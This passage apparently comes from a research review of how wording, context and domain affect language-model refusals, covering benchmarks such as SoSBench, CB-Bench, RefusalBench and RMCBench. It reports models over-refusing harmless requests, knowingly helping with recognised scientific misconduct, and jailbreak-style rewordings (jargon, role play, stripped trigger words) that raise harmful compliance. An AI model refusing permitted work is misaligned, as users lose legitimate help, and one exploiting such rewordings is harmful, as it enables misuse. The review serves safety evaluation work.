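*o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models with the same six styles and five persuasion techniques. Software wrote three harmful prompts for each combination of style, technique and topic, and the 14 topics brought the total to 1,260 prompts. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave 151 unsafe answers. Technical terms and role play produced the most, followed by questions and misspellings. Slang and uncommon dialects made up a third of the prompts but led to only 8% of the unsafe answers.

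A test version of OpenAI's o3-mini gave 15 unsafe answers, too few to compare styles. A filter blocked 565 of the prompts before they reached the model, so the low number reflects OpenAI's whole system, not just the model's own refusals.

Arrieta and colleagues found little difference between persuasion techniques, which seems to conflict with *SORRY-Bench*. But all their prompts used some persuasion technique, so the experiment couldn't compare persuasion with no persuasion. It also had no plainly worded prompts to compare with the technical ones. And because the software wrote new prompts for each combination, the prompts in one style may have been more harmful than those in another. The result for DeepSeek-R1 is consistent with *SORRY-Bench* on which styles are most troublesome, but it doesn't measure the effect of changing style alone.

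*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) tested how eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, respond to requests for help with scientific misconduct, such as fabricating data. It used an existing benchmark of 270 research situations, each with one legitimate request and four misconduct requests that range from openly dishonest to covert. The models refused 85% of the most openly dishonest requests but only 33% of the most covert ones.

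The models usually recognised the misconduct. When Meguimtsop and Acuna asked them separately whether fulfilling a request would be misconduct, they said yes for 98% of the most open requests and 91% of the most covert. They still helped with 66% of the covert requests they had identified as misconduct. Across all four levels of openness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped with 5.9% of the requests it had recognised as misconduct, while GPT-4o helped with 72.5%.

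Recognition came partly from general suspicion, because the models also labelled about a quarter of the legitimate requests as misconduct. Asking a model directly about misconduct also makes it look for misconduct, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model was considering the issue when it helped. Telling the models to assess each request before responding raised refusals of misconduct requests from 58% to 87%, while wrong refusals of legitimate requests rose only from 2% to 6%. The models could therefore tell most of the harmful requests from the legitimate ones but often didn't do so unless asked. This is hard to explain if covert wording works by hiding the harm from the model.

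### Changing the context around a question

Wu and colleagues built their benchmark, CB-Bench, around the grid of wording and consequence. Each request has a background sentence, which gives context and the user's intent, and a question sentence, which contains the task. The background can be alarming or innocent. The question always uses neutral language, but its answer can be harmful or harmless. Combining two backgrounds with two questions gives four requests, one for each cell of the grid.

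For example, the harmless question might be how to stop a running program. One background could say that the user is tidying up a computer, and the other that the user wants to destroy the program once and for all, but the answer would be the same. In the other half of the group, the same kinds of background would precede a question about a hazardous procedure X. GPT-4o drafted the sentences, and the researchers checked them by hand and kept 150 groups, ten for each of 15 subjects.

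None of the 12 models tested kept both harmful compliance and over-refusal low on the mismatched requests. Six had harmful compliance rates of 17% to 22% but over-refusal rates of 38% to 65%. The other six had over-refusal rates of 5% to 27% but harmful compliance rates of 57% to 84%.

Differences in caution alone could produce such a split, but some models were also better than others at telling the cases apart. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B and Meta's Llama 3 8B had almost the same rate of harmful compliance, at 17% and 18%, but their over-refusal rates were 46% and 65%. Less caution can't explain GPT-OSS-20B's lower over-refusal rate, because a less cautious model would also have helped with more harmful requests.

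Wu and colleagues conclude that current methods of training models to reason make the problem worse, mainly by increasing over-refusal. Results for Qwen3-30B support this, since the reasoning version's harmful compliance was 2 points lower than the ordinary version's but its over-refusal was 19 points higher. However, four of the other reasoning models had over-refusal rates below 10% and failed mainly by answering harmful requests. The scores also changed when the judge read only the final answer instead of both the reasoning and the answer. The evidence that reasoning has a general effect is therefore weak. Model size had no consistent effect either. Larger Gemma 3 models complied more and over-refused less, while Qwen2.5 models showed no steady trend.

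CB-Bench provides less evidence about jargon than its framing in terms of surface wording suggests, because its questions are all neutral and the sentence that changes describes the situation and the user's purpose. A model that reacts to this sentence is responding to information about the user, which developers sometimes want. Refusing a harmless question after an alarming background is clearly a mistake if the answer couldn't help with the user's stated aim, but less clearly if it could.

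In a simpler experiment, Wu and colleagues tested how two instructions changed Qwen2.5-7B's responses to persuasive rewordings of harmful requests. The model complied with 73% of the requests with neither instruction, 35% with a general instruction about safety, and 27% with an instruction to think about consequences. Both instructions also made it refuse more safe questions. It answered 66% of the safe questions in *XSTest* with neither instruction, 46% with the safety instruction, and 50% with the one about consequences. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern. The instruction about consequences worked better than the safety instruction on both measures, but not against every other type of attack.

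### Harmless requests that sound harmful

Current models almost never refuse the safe questions in *XSTest*, such as the one about killing a Python process. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave them to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of the questions, compared with 38% for Llama 2 in 2023. Developers have had these questions for three years and may have trained on similar ones, so the low rates don't prove that models have stopped relying on wording elsewhere.

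OR-Bench is a larger collection of 80,000 harmless prompts that an automated process rewrote to look toxic. On its difficult subset of 1,319 prompts, the same six models refused between 6.2% (Claude Opus 5) and 32.8% (Claude Haiku 4.5). These figures exclude requests stopped by a company's separate filter. The filter blocked another 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, so it caused nearly three-quarters of the wrong refusals a user of that model would see. Because a machine wrote the prompts, people might not agree that every one is harmless, but the gap between the two benchmarks is large. Models seem to have learned to handle familiar trigger words better than less familiar ones.

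Wording can also have a large effect when a request contains no trigger words. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) examined requests to recommend local businesses and professionals. In one of its three set-ups, requests for a list never led to a refusal, but requests for advice, or about whom to trust, led to refusals 64% to 84% of the time when they concerned doctors or nursing homes. No wording led to a refusal for restaurants. However, this comparison changes both the wording of the request and the content of the answer, and a model may be willing to name several doctors but refuse to vouch for one.

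### Stating a profession or purpose

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, found that three of four small open models refused harmless prompts more often when told that the user was a legal professional. If the models had treated the profession as evidence of good intentions, they should have refused less often. The researchers gave the models 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, with and without an opening statement that the user was a defence lawyer or legal counsel to a national supreme court. Both statements significantly increased refusals in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus. Qwen 3 refused only 21 of the prompts without a statement, and its small changes were not statistically significant.

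The supreme court role generally increased refusals more than the defence lawyer role did. For Gemma 4 and Apertus, both legal roles caused more refusals than a message telling the model to ignore its usual restrictions. Kucherenko and colleagues then asked the models to extract key information from passages of real Swiss court judgments. In English, mentioning the supreme court raised Llama 3.1's refusal rate from 19% to 69%. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 still refused almost no requests, so the effect is far from universal even among small models.

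The forum post *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a smaller test with a similar result, in which models had to turn harmful queries into safe paraphrases. The test ran 100 items three times each on four models. Adding the stated purpose "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave partial or poor answers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. The task was harmless, but its input contained harmful text, and the phrase may have drawn attention to it.

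In another test, saying who would benefit made no clear difference to how often the model refused. Jordan prepared pairs of requests for Claude Haiku 4.5 that differed only in whether the result would help other people or the user. The model refused 74.8% of the requests meant to help other people and 76.5% of those meant to help the user, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results seem to conflict with *SORRY-Bench*, in which citing an authority greatly increased compliance. However, the experiments used different models and requests, and stating one's own job is not the same as citing an authority. Developers may also have since trained models on harmful requests with false professional claims, so that such a claim now prompts a refusal, as a trigger word does. Kucherenko and colleagues did not identify the cause. Professional-sounding text does not always make a model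 more likely to comply, and *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that specialist context made refusals less likely mainly for hazards in the same field.

### Changing what the answer would contain

Jordan's paper contains some of the clearest evidence that refusal depends on more than vocabulary. Jordan started with public collections of prompts and selected those that one of the six models had refused. After leaving out the plainly harmful collections, Jordan gave the model each remaining prompt four more times and kept those it sometimes refused and sometimes answered. This gave 400 model-prompt pairs. Two classifier models, which were not shown the tested models' responses, both labeled the prompt in 324 of these pairs as a request for something usable, such as a procedure, script or template.

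For 265 of the 324 cases, Jordan had a version of the prompt that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The model concerned received this version four times, and in 263 of the 265 cases it never clearly refused. The models sometimes answered the original prompts too, but Jordan calculated that only about 29 of the 265 would have had four answers without a refusal if the rewriting had made no difference. A stricter count, in which any disagreement between the two judges counts against the new version, gives 257.

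The kind of answer changed but the topic did not, so the topic alone could not have caused the original refusals. Someone can use a script or a set of instructions directly, while an explanation usually needs further work. A model that considered consequences would make this kind of distinction.

However, a model could make the same distinction with a shortcut, because requests for explanations may contain words such as "explain" or "why" that rarely appear in harmful training examples. To rule this out, an experiment would need a second set of rewritten requests, with different words that still asked for the same usable content. Jordan acknowledges that this comparison is missing. The prompts also came from harmless and controversial collections, so the result doesn't show that models would distinguish equally well between dangerous instructions and dangerous explanations.

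*SORRY-Bench* partly substitutes for the missing comparison. It reworded commands as questions that were meant to request the same content. Compliance changed by 2 points or less in five of the eight models and fell by 8 to 13 points in the other three. Phrasing a request as a question was therefore not enough to remove refusals, at least in older models.

Meguimtsop and Acuna found a much larger effect when they turned instructions to carry out misconduct into questions about whether it would be acceptable. Refusals rose from 52% to 88%. The new wording asked the models to judge the act instead of helping with it. The models could usually recognise the problem, so whether they acted on it depended on the form of the request. However, part of the rise may reflect what counts as a refusal, because a reply that only says the act is wrong gives no help with the misconduct but fully answers the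 question about acceptability.

Earlier turns in a conversation can also change whether a model refuses a request, even when the request's wording and consequence stay the same. Jordan's main experiment tested the door-in-the-face technique, in which a person first asks for too much, is turned down, and then asks for less. The final request was always one of 60 questions asking for a negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which airline is worst in some respect. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of these when they came first and 65.8% after it had refused a more extreme version. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. Asking a harmless factual question beforehand lowered compliance in all nine models, by 4 to 35 percentage points. These requests carried little risk, and the technique did not significantly increase compliance with refused prompts from public benchmarks. But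 most wording experiments send each request in a new conversation, and a model may respond differently to the same request partway through a longer one.

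## Benchmarks of specialist hazards in science and code

Most of the requests in *SORRY-Bench* and similar rewording experiments take no expertise to understand. Researchers have built separate benchmarks for hazards that only a chemist or a programmer would recognise. Models that refuse almost every harmful request in general safety tests often answer a large share of those in specialist tests.

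### How SoSBench works

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SoSBench*, collected 3,000 harmful prompts, 500 each for chemistry, biology, medicine, pharmacology, physics and psychology. They took hazardous substances and concepts from official documents, such as the top hazard ratings in a US fire-safety standard and the international rules for transporting radioactive material. They added technical and informal names from scientific databases, put the terms into templates for harmful requests, and had GPT-4o-mini write more varied versions. They wanted prompts that would look innocent to a layperson and harmful to an expert, so most of the requests sound harmless.

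The official lists differ in how dangerous their contents are. The chemistry terms come from the most severe hazard class, while the medicine and psychology terms come from standard classifications of illnesses and mental disorders, which don't list hazards. In those two fields, the harm comes from what the prompt asks the model to do.

GPT-5 judged whether each answer broke a detailed safety policy. It agreed with the researchers' hand labels on 85% of a sample, compared with 64% for a keyword search. The policy prohibits answers that promote or romanticise a harmful act, as well as working instructions. When Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 sort the prompts by task, only 24% were mainly requests for instructions or procedures, and 37% fell under "misuse writing". The compliance rate, which they call the policy violation rate, can therefore include answers that contain no usable instructions.

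### Results across models and sciences

The 26 models in the main comparison date from August 2025 or earlier. Their compliance rates ranged from 10.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet with thinking (a mode in which the model reasons before answering) to 87.8% for a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Seven models were below 25% and nine were above 70%. The table shows a selection of the results.

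| Model | All six fields | Chemistry | Pharmacology |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking** | 10.6% | 15.8% | 11.2% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking** | 14.1% | 10.8% | 37.4% |
| **GPT-5** | 20.4% | 12.2% | 41.8% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 42.7% | 30.8% | 78.4% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 50.3% | 31.4% | 85.0% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 84.9% | 83.4% | 96.4% |

GPT-4.1 complied with almost nothing in AdvBench, an older collection of general harmful requests. A different judge, Meta's guard model Llama Guard, scored the AdvBench answers, but this probably explains little of the gap, because Llama Guard was almost as accurate as GPT-5 on the hand-labelled SoSBench answers.

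The paper gives DeepSeek-R1's compliance rate as 84.9% in its abstract and results table but 79.1% in its conclusion. The lower number is probably left over from an earlier version. According to Inspect Evals' *SOS BENCH*, the documentation for a software implementation of the benchmark, the paper it follows used GPT-4.1 as the judge. If a change of judge between versions caused the discrepancy, differences of a few points between models deserve little weight.

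Pharmacology had the highest compliance rate of the six fields in 24 of the 26 models. Average compliance across models was 68% in pharmacology and 42% in chemistry. Jiang and colleagues suggest that earlier benchmarks covered pharmacology less, so developers trained models on it less, which would be a case of mismatched generalisation. Differences in severity could also explain the pattern. The pharmacology terms include controlled drugs with accepted medical uses, whereas the chemistry terms are among the most dangerous substances in their official standard. A model that weighed possible harm against the chance of an innocent purpose should refuse less often in pharmacology, though not as rarely as GPT-4.1 did.

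Jiang and colleagues also tested six models with specialist scientific training. Compliance rates ranged from 59% for the chemistry model ChemDFM to 92% for the biomedical model BioMistral. The researchers suggest that training on specialist text may have weakened earlier safety training, or that the developers added too little safety training afterwards. The benchmark results can't show which explanation is right, because they don't include each model before its specialist training. But the failures were not concentrated in the models' own fields. ChemDFM complied least often in chemistry, at 45%, and BioMistral complied no more often in biology than overall. This fits generally weak refusal training better than it fits specialist knowledge advancing faster than safety in one subject.

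Larger models were sometimes safer. In the family distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the compliance rate fell steadily from 94.8% at 1.5 billion parameters to 87.8% at 70 billion. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it stayed roughly flat and rose slightly at the largest size. Jiang and colleagues propose that scale helps only when safety training grows along with knowledge, which resembles the "safety-capability parity" that Wei and colleagues called for. Jiang and colleagues did not vary the amount of safety training, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

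The effect of reasoning on compliance depended on the model and on whether the judge could read the reasoning. Turning on thinking cut Claude 3.7 Sonnet's compliance rate from 42.7% to 14.1%, but Claude 4.1 Opus's only from 17.7% to 14.5%. Giving models more room to reason slightly lowered the rate in two models that hide their reasoning and raised it in two that show it. The judge treated visible reasoning as part of the answer, so a model could fail because of its reasoning even if it refused at the end.

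### Why SoSBench can't isolate register

SoSBench has no plain-language version of each technical prompt, so its compliance rate can't separate three possible reasons for a model's answer. The scientific vocabulary might contain no trigger words, the model's refusal training might have included few examples from that field, or the model might not have connected an obscure name with a known hazard. Ignorance could also make a model look safe if it simply couldn't answer. As a rough check, Jiang and colleagues asked five models whether they knew enough to answer harmless questions about the same scientific terms. The models mostly said yes, including for prompts they had refused, so most of the safe answers were probably real refusals. However, a model's report about its own knowledge is weak evidence.

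The way prompts were selected also affects the compliance rates. Three small models answered candidate prompts during construction, and prompts that had led to harmful answers were more likely to be kept. This makes the benchmark good at finding weaknesses, but its compliance rates are probably higher than they would be on an ordinary sample of hazardous scientific requests. They may be especially high for models related to those three, which came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

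SoSBench also contains no harmless prompts. A model that refused every question about chemistry would get a perfect score, so a low compliance rate doesn't show that a model can tell dangerous science from ordinary science.

### Keeping the task the same and changing the risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability by keeping the scientific style fixed and changing the hazard. It contains 47 sets of three prompts about computational protein design. The task is the same throughout each set, but the target is first a harmless human protein, then a borderline protein from a serious pathogen, and then a dual-use protein from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. A model that reacted only to technical style would refuse all three equally often.

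The researchers gave each prompt to 19 models five times in May 2026. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. The table shows some results by risk level from the project's leaderboard, Applied Scientific Intelligence's *RefusalBench*.

| Model | Harmless target | Borderline target | Dual-use target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.20** | 3% | 54% | 82% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 32% | 91% | 100% |
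| **GPT-5.5** | 58% | 52% | 88% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 77% | 96% | 100% |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 91% | 97% | 95% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 4% | 3% | 17% |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 0% | 0% | 1% |

Grok 4.20 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved very differently depending on a request's target, so its scientific style alone did not determine whether they refused. Kimi K2.6 refused nearly every request, while Mistral Large 3 refused almost none. Claude Opus 4.7 refused three-quarters of the harmless prompts, though it would look extremely safe on a benchmark made only of hazardous ones.

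Some of these refusals may not come from the language model. Of the refusals by Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same policy code, and Weidener and colleagues attribute the pattern to the company's access system, not to case-by-case reasoning by the model. The same model might therefore give different results through another provider.

The risk levels also differ in wording. In an example that Weidener and colleagues print, the dual-use prompt calls its target a toxin and a "select agent", a US legal category for dangerous pathogens and toxins, while the harmless version contains no such label. Models could therefore produce much of the pattern in the table by reacting to trigger words, without assessing consequences. Refusing the dual-use prompts also may not be right, because a protein that binds to a toxin can help to detect or neutralise it. RefusalBench does show that technical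 language alone doesn't reliably get requests past current systems, and that some of them refuse many harmless requests despite it.

### Harmful requests in prose and in code

*RMCBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 early models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on 282 prose requests for malicious code and 191 requests that supplied malicious code for the model to complete or translate into another programming language. On average, the models refused 40.4% of the prose requests and 11.5% of those containing code. All 11 refused less often when the request contained code, and GPT-4's refusal rate fell from 53.9% to 8.9%.

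Chen and colleagues suggest that models may be less sensitive to harm when the input is code. But the code requests also differed in how much an answer would add. Someone who asks for a translation already has a complete malicious program, and the completion tasks left out fewer than four lines on average. If a model's refusals depended only on how much its answer would help, it might refuse these requests less often than a request to write the whole program. The benchmark varied both the form of the request and the value of the answer at once, so it can't show how much of the gap came from form.

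The prose requests allow a more direct comparison of wording. Models refused 60.8% of the 80 requests that contained openly malicious keywords and 28.4% of the 102 that described a malicious function without them. Again, all 11 models refused the first group more often. The researchers sorted existing requests by their keywords instead of writing matched pairs, so the two groups may also differ in severity. Still, this consistent 32-point gap is what one would expect if the models relied on wording as a shortcut for judging harm.

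RedCode, another benchmark from 2024, gave the opposite result. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reports that software agents refused RedCode's risky instructions less often when they were written in ordinary language than when they were written as code. RedCode tested whether agents would carry out risky operations, while RMCBench tested whether models would write malicious programs. Because the results conflict and the tasks differ, there is little basis for saying that models are generally less careful with code than with prose.

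Later benchmarks mostly test particular kinds of misuse, and refusal rates vary widely. Young and Moody, who reviewed 13 collections of malicious-code prompts, report an average refusal rate of 60.9% across 29 models on the plain requests behind *MalwareBench* (2025). On *CIRCLE* (2025), which asks models to run code that would exhaust a computer's memory, processor or storage, OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of risky requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. The two benchmarks use different requests and scoring methods, so the lower rates on *CIRCLE* don't show that models became less safe. None of the 13 collections Young and Moody reviewed came with a standard measure of how well several raters agreed on its refusal labels.

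Newer models can do much better. *Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests, reports how models handled malicious, dual-use and harmless tasks in the company's programming tool, Claude Code. Claude Mythos Preview refused 96.7% of the malicious requests and completed 92.8% of the dual-use and harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.9% and completed 97.5%, although it ran with an extra safety reminder that Mythos Preview did not have. Anthropic also reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in this tool much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also over-refuses more. The trade-off between accepting malicious requests and refusing legitimate ones therefore remains, but at much higher refusal rates than the 2024 benchmarks found.

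Refusals learned in conversation may also not carry over fully to agents that operate software. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted by The Decoder, Anthropic found some kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only conversations. It concluded that its standard training was probably less effective when the model controlled a graphical interface. This supports mismatched generalisation more directly than the prose and code comparisons do, since Anthropic knows how it trained the model, but the tests were only a pilot.

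### Working code and security knowledge

Young and Moody report that 13 models built for programming refused to explain malicious software more often than they refused to write it. If refusals depended on consequences, the opposite should be true. In an unpublished companion study, these models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but answered many more requests for malicious code, with a gap of 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points depending on the model.

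This conflicts with Jordan's finding that general-purpose models almost never refused to explain topics on which they had refused to provide usable material. Competing objectives could explain the difference, because programming models are trained so heavily to write the code that users ask for. The choice of prompts could also explain it. According to *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026), all the information requests prepared for the companion study came from AdvBench, while the code requests came from AdvBench and three other collections. AdvBench is old and widely used, and models almost always refuse its plain prompts. The programming models may have had more training on requests like those in AdvBench than on requests for malicious code.

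Separating the two kinds of request is still useful, because a single refusal rate can hide the fact that a model declines to discuss malware but will write it. The distinction also seems clear enough to apply consistently. In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), a largely new panel of five AI judges classified 3,133 prompts that an earlier panel had already sorted, and the two panels agreed on 94% of them.

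### What an answer is worth to a misuser

A compliance rate gives a vague paragraph and a complete working method the same weight. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, propose a score for scientific answers that separates them:

$$S = H \times R \times \frac{E + N}{8}$$

*H* is the severity of the hazard in the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it doesn't. *E* is a rating from 1 to 4 of how close the answer is to something a person could carry out. *N* is a rating on the same scale of how much the answer adds to what is publicly available, including by combining scattered facts. An answer that counts as compliance can therefore score anywhere from 0.25 to 5.

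Domain experts agreed much more when they rated these parts separately. Three doctoral researchers assessed answers to 173 high-risk questions, spending about an hour and a half on each. Their chance-corrected agreement, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.57 for a single judgement of harm, 0.81 for *E* and 0.77 for *N*. Much of the disagreement about whether a scientific answer is harmful may therefore come from people weighing usability and novelty differently.

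The rule for combining the parts of the formula is a choice rather than an empirical finding. A useless answer to a question of the highest severity scores 5 × 2/8 = 1.25, while a fully usable and novel answer to a question of the lowest severity scores 1. Li and colleagues also classified the questions in earlier benchmarks and found that SoSBench's tend to have lower severity levels. Its compliance rates may therefore be a better measure of help with ordinary illegal or harmful activity than of help with catastrophic misuse.

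*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial of what people could do with models' answers, which scores for text can't establish. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to eight weeks to complete five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3 and, near the end, GPT-5. The models ran without the safety classifiers that might have blocked answers.

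The main test was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), and the difference was not statistically significant. The models gave step-by-step help with some procedures but often supplied incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

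The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. People who used them got further than the internet group on 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that access to the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

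The result makes it hard to treat a high compliance rate in biology as a direct measure of danger, at least for novices using models from mid-2025. But the result is a poor guide to the most serious cases, because a trained biologist could spot wrong answers and ask better questions. People who can phrase a harmful request in convincing laboratory prose are also more likely to have that training than the participants were. Hong and colleagues warn against using their estimate as a worst case, and models have improved considerably since the trial.

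The result also doesn't carry over to software, where someone misusing an answer may need no manual skill. In *JAWS-Bench* (2025), one of the collections that Young and Moody reviewed, programming agents accepted 61% of malicious text requests, and 27% produced code that ran from start to finish. Code that runs can still fail against a real target, but the person who receives it has far less left to do than someone with a laboratory protocol.

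## Audits of safety datasets

General safety tests may contain too few harmful requests in technical language to reveal the failures that specialist benchmarks find. If so, developers who rely on the general tests will overestimate how safe their models are. Refusal training data may have the same gap, as mismatched generalisation would suggest. Researchers have audited several public datasets of both kinds, but most companies keep their refusal data private, so the evidence about that data is mostly indirect.

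### Trigger words and near-duplicates

*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) examines two popular test sets, AdvBench (520 harmful requests) and the standard version of HarmBench (200). More than 5,700 papers cite these datasets or benchmarks derived from them, such as SORRY-Bench.

The audit combined the two datasets and listed the 40 most frequent words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases, leaving out function words and common instructions such as "write". Trigger words dominated the lists. Some, such as "steal", were hostile by themselves, while others were incriminating only in phrases such as "without getting caught". Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely describe their plans so openly.

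These lists show the pattern clearly but don't measure its extent. A word can be frequent because it appears in many copies of the same request. The lists also don't give the share of requests that contain at least one trigger word. The argument about attackers relies on general literature about deception and computer security, not a comparison with real harmful requests.

To measure repetition, Golchin and Wetter used a small language model to turn each request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared every pair of requests in a dataset using cosine similarity:

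$$\text{similarity}(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here *u* and *v* are the two embeddings. The similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same. A request counted as unique if its similarity to every other request in the dataset was below a chosen threshold.

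For comparison, the researchers took random samples of GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. They made each sample the same size as a safety dataset, because an item in a larger collection has more chances to resemble another. The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.85.

| Safety dataset | Unique requests | Unique problems in a mathematics sample of the same size |
|---|---|---|
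| **AdvBench** | About 11% | Nearly 94% |
| **HarmBench** | 84% | 96.5% |

Over 45% of AdvBench requests had a near-duplicate in the dataset at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% did at 0.99. When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, only 207 of AdvBench's 520 requests remained, compared with all 200 of HarmBench's. A model that refuses one request in a group will probably refuse the others, so a perfect score on AdvBench is weaker evidence of safety than refusing 520 distinct requests would be.

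Comparing AdvBench with mathematics problems can make AdvBench look more repetitive than it is, because the problems usually run to several sentences with different names, objects and numbers, while AdvBench requests are short and often begin with the same words. The researchers chose an embedding model that should reduce the effect of these shared openings. At a similarity threshold of 0.85, two requests about different crimes might still count as duplicates, so the figures for 0.95 and 0.99 are stronger evidence of repetition.

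Neither measurement shows what register the requests are written in. A dataset written entirely in laboratory prose could be just as repetitive, so the evidence that technical phrasings are scarce comes mainly from the trigger words. When Golchin and Wetter rewrote the requests without trigger words, ten models that had refused most of the originals answered most of the new versions. The rewriting also changed the setting of some requests, so vocabulary may not explain the whole difference. Both authors work for Labelbox, a data-labelling company that could benefit if developers decided they needed better datasets, but their duplicate counts are easy to check because both datasets are public.

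### Topics, sentence forms and specialist terms

Before writing SORRY-Bench, Xie and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the requests in ten earlier datasets by topic, into 44 categories. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and breaking into computer systems were over-represented, while self-harm appeared slightly more than a third as often as the most frequent categories. Crimes involving animals and violations of personal privacy were also rare.

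The earlier datasets covered at least one technical topic, breaking into computer systems. But a person can ask for help with hacking in everyday words, so counting topics would not show whether the datasets lacked technical phrasing.

AdvBench also lacks variety in sentence form, since all its requests are commands. SORRY-Bench's original requests are commands too, but Xie and colleagues did this to have a fixed starting point for their rewordings. Technical terms weakened refusals much more consistently than questions did, so older tests probably miss more failures because they have too little technical vocabulary than because they have too few questions.

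Different datasets have different gaps. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) grouped prompts by meaning and found that the WildGuardMix dataset covered self-harm well, while Gretel's dataset covered privacy more than suicide. Combining datasets could fill some of these gaps, but developers may not combine them. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, found that model releases and popular benchmarks used only a small fraction of them. It also found a trend towards fully synthetic data and a clear lack of naturalistic data, which makes it hard to check whether the wording in safety datasets resembles what people actually write.

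Jiang and colleagues compared SoSBench, their benchmark of scientific hazards, with two general tests, AdvBench and StrongREJECT. They calculated embeddings for 300 prompts from each and plotted them in two dimensions using t-SNE. SoSBench covered a much broader area, and most of that area contained no prompts from the other two. This suggests that general tests leave out much of the specialist material on which models had high compliance rates.

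However, the map is only a rough guide to variety. t-SNE is designed to keep similar items close together but doesn't preserve distances across the whole map, and the researchers did not report a numerical measure of spread. The comparison also does not separate vocabulary from subject matter. Prompts about six sciences would probably spread out even if they all used the same sentence structure. Jiang and colleagues took some of their starting templates from AdvBench, so SoSBench may have more variety in its specialist terms than in its ways of asking for help.

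### Public training data

Gaps in test sets affect what models learn only if the training data has similar gaps. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a public training dataset from 2022 that developers have used to train more than 200 models. To create it, crowdworkers talked with a language model. In the "helpful" part they asked for advice or help, and in the "harmless" part they tried to get harmful responses, without being given a definition of harm. They then compared pairs of responses, choosing the more helpful one in the first part and the more harmful one in the second.

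The helpful and harmless parts had very different vocabularies. Many entries in the helpful part were about food, and words such as "oregano" were frequent, while the harmless part contained many slurs and words about crime. An automatic analysis found only one topic in both, made up of general words about the conversation itself. The crowdworkers' attempts to get harmful responses fell into ten groups, including racist language, theft, drugs, violence and pranks. None was specifically scientific or technical, although broad groups such as drugs may include some technical requests.

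A model trained on data like this can easily learn the shortcut of judging requests by their wording. Harmful requests written in the style of ordinary professional work would make that shortcut less reliable, but the audit gives little evidence that the dataset contains many of them.

The dataset also gives few good examples of how to refuse. Chehbouni and colleagues classified about 4,200 of the responses that crowdworkers had chosen as less harmful. Only 11.8% refused appropriately or explained the harm. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but better than the alternative. A model trained on this data might therefore fail to refuse reliably because the examples are poor, as well as because they cover too few kinds of request.

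Newer public training data is more varied, and its harmful prompts aren't limited to short, blunt commands. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) describes WildJailbreak, a collection with 82,728 disguised harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal. It also has 78,710 harmless prompts that resemble attempts to get around refusals, which should make it harder for a model to treat an unusual style as proof of harm. A sample of 2,000 of the disguised harmful prompts averaged 142 tokens, compared with 18 for HarmBench requests. These figures don't show how many of the disguised prompts use technical language.

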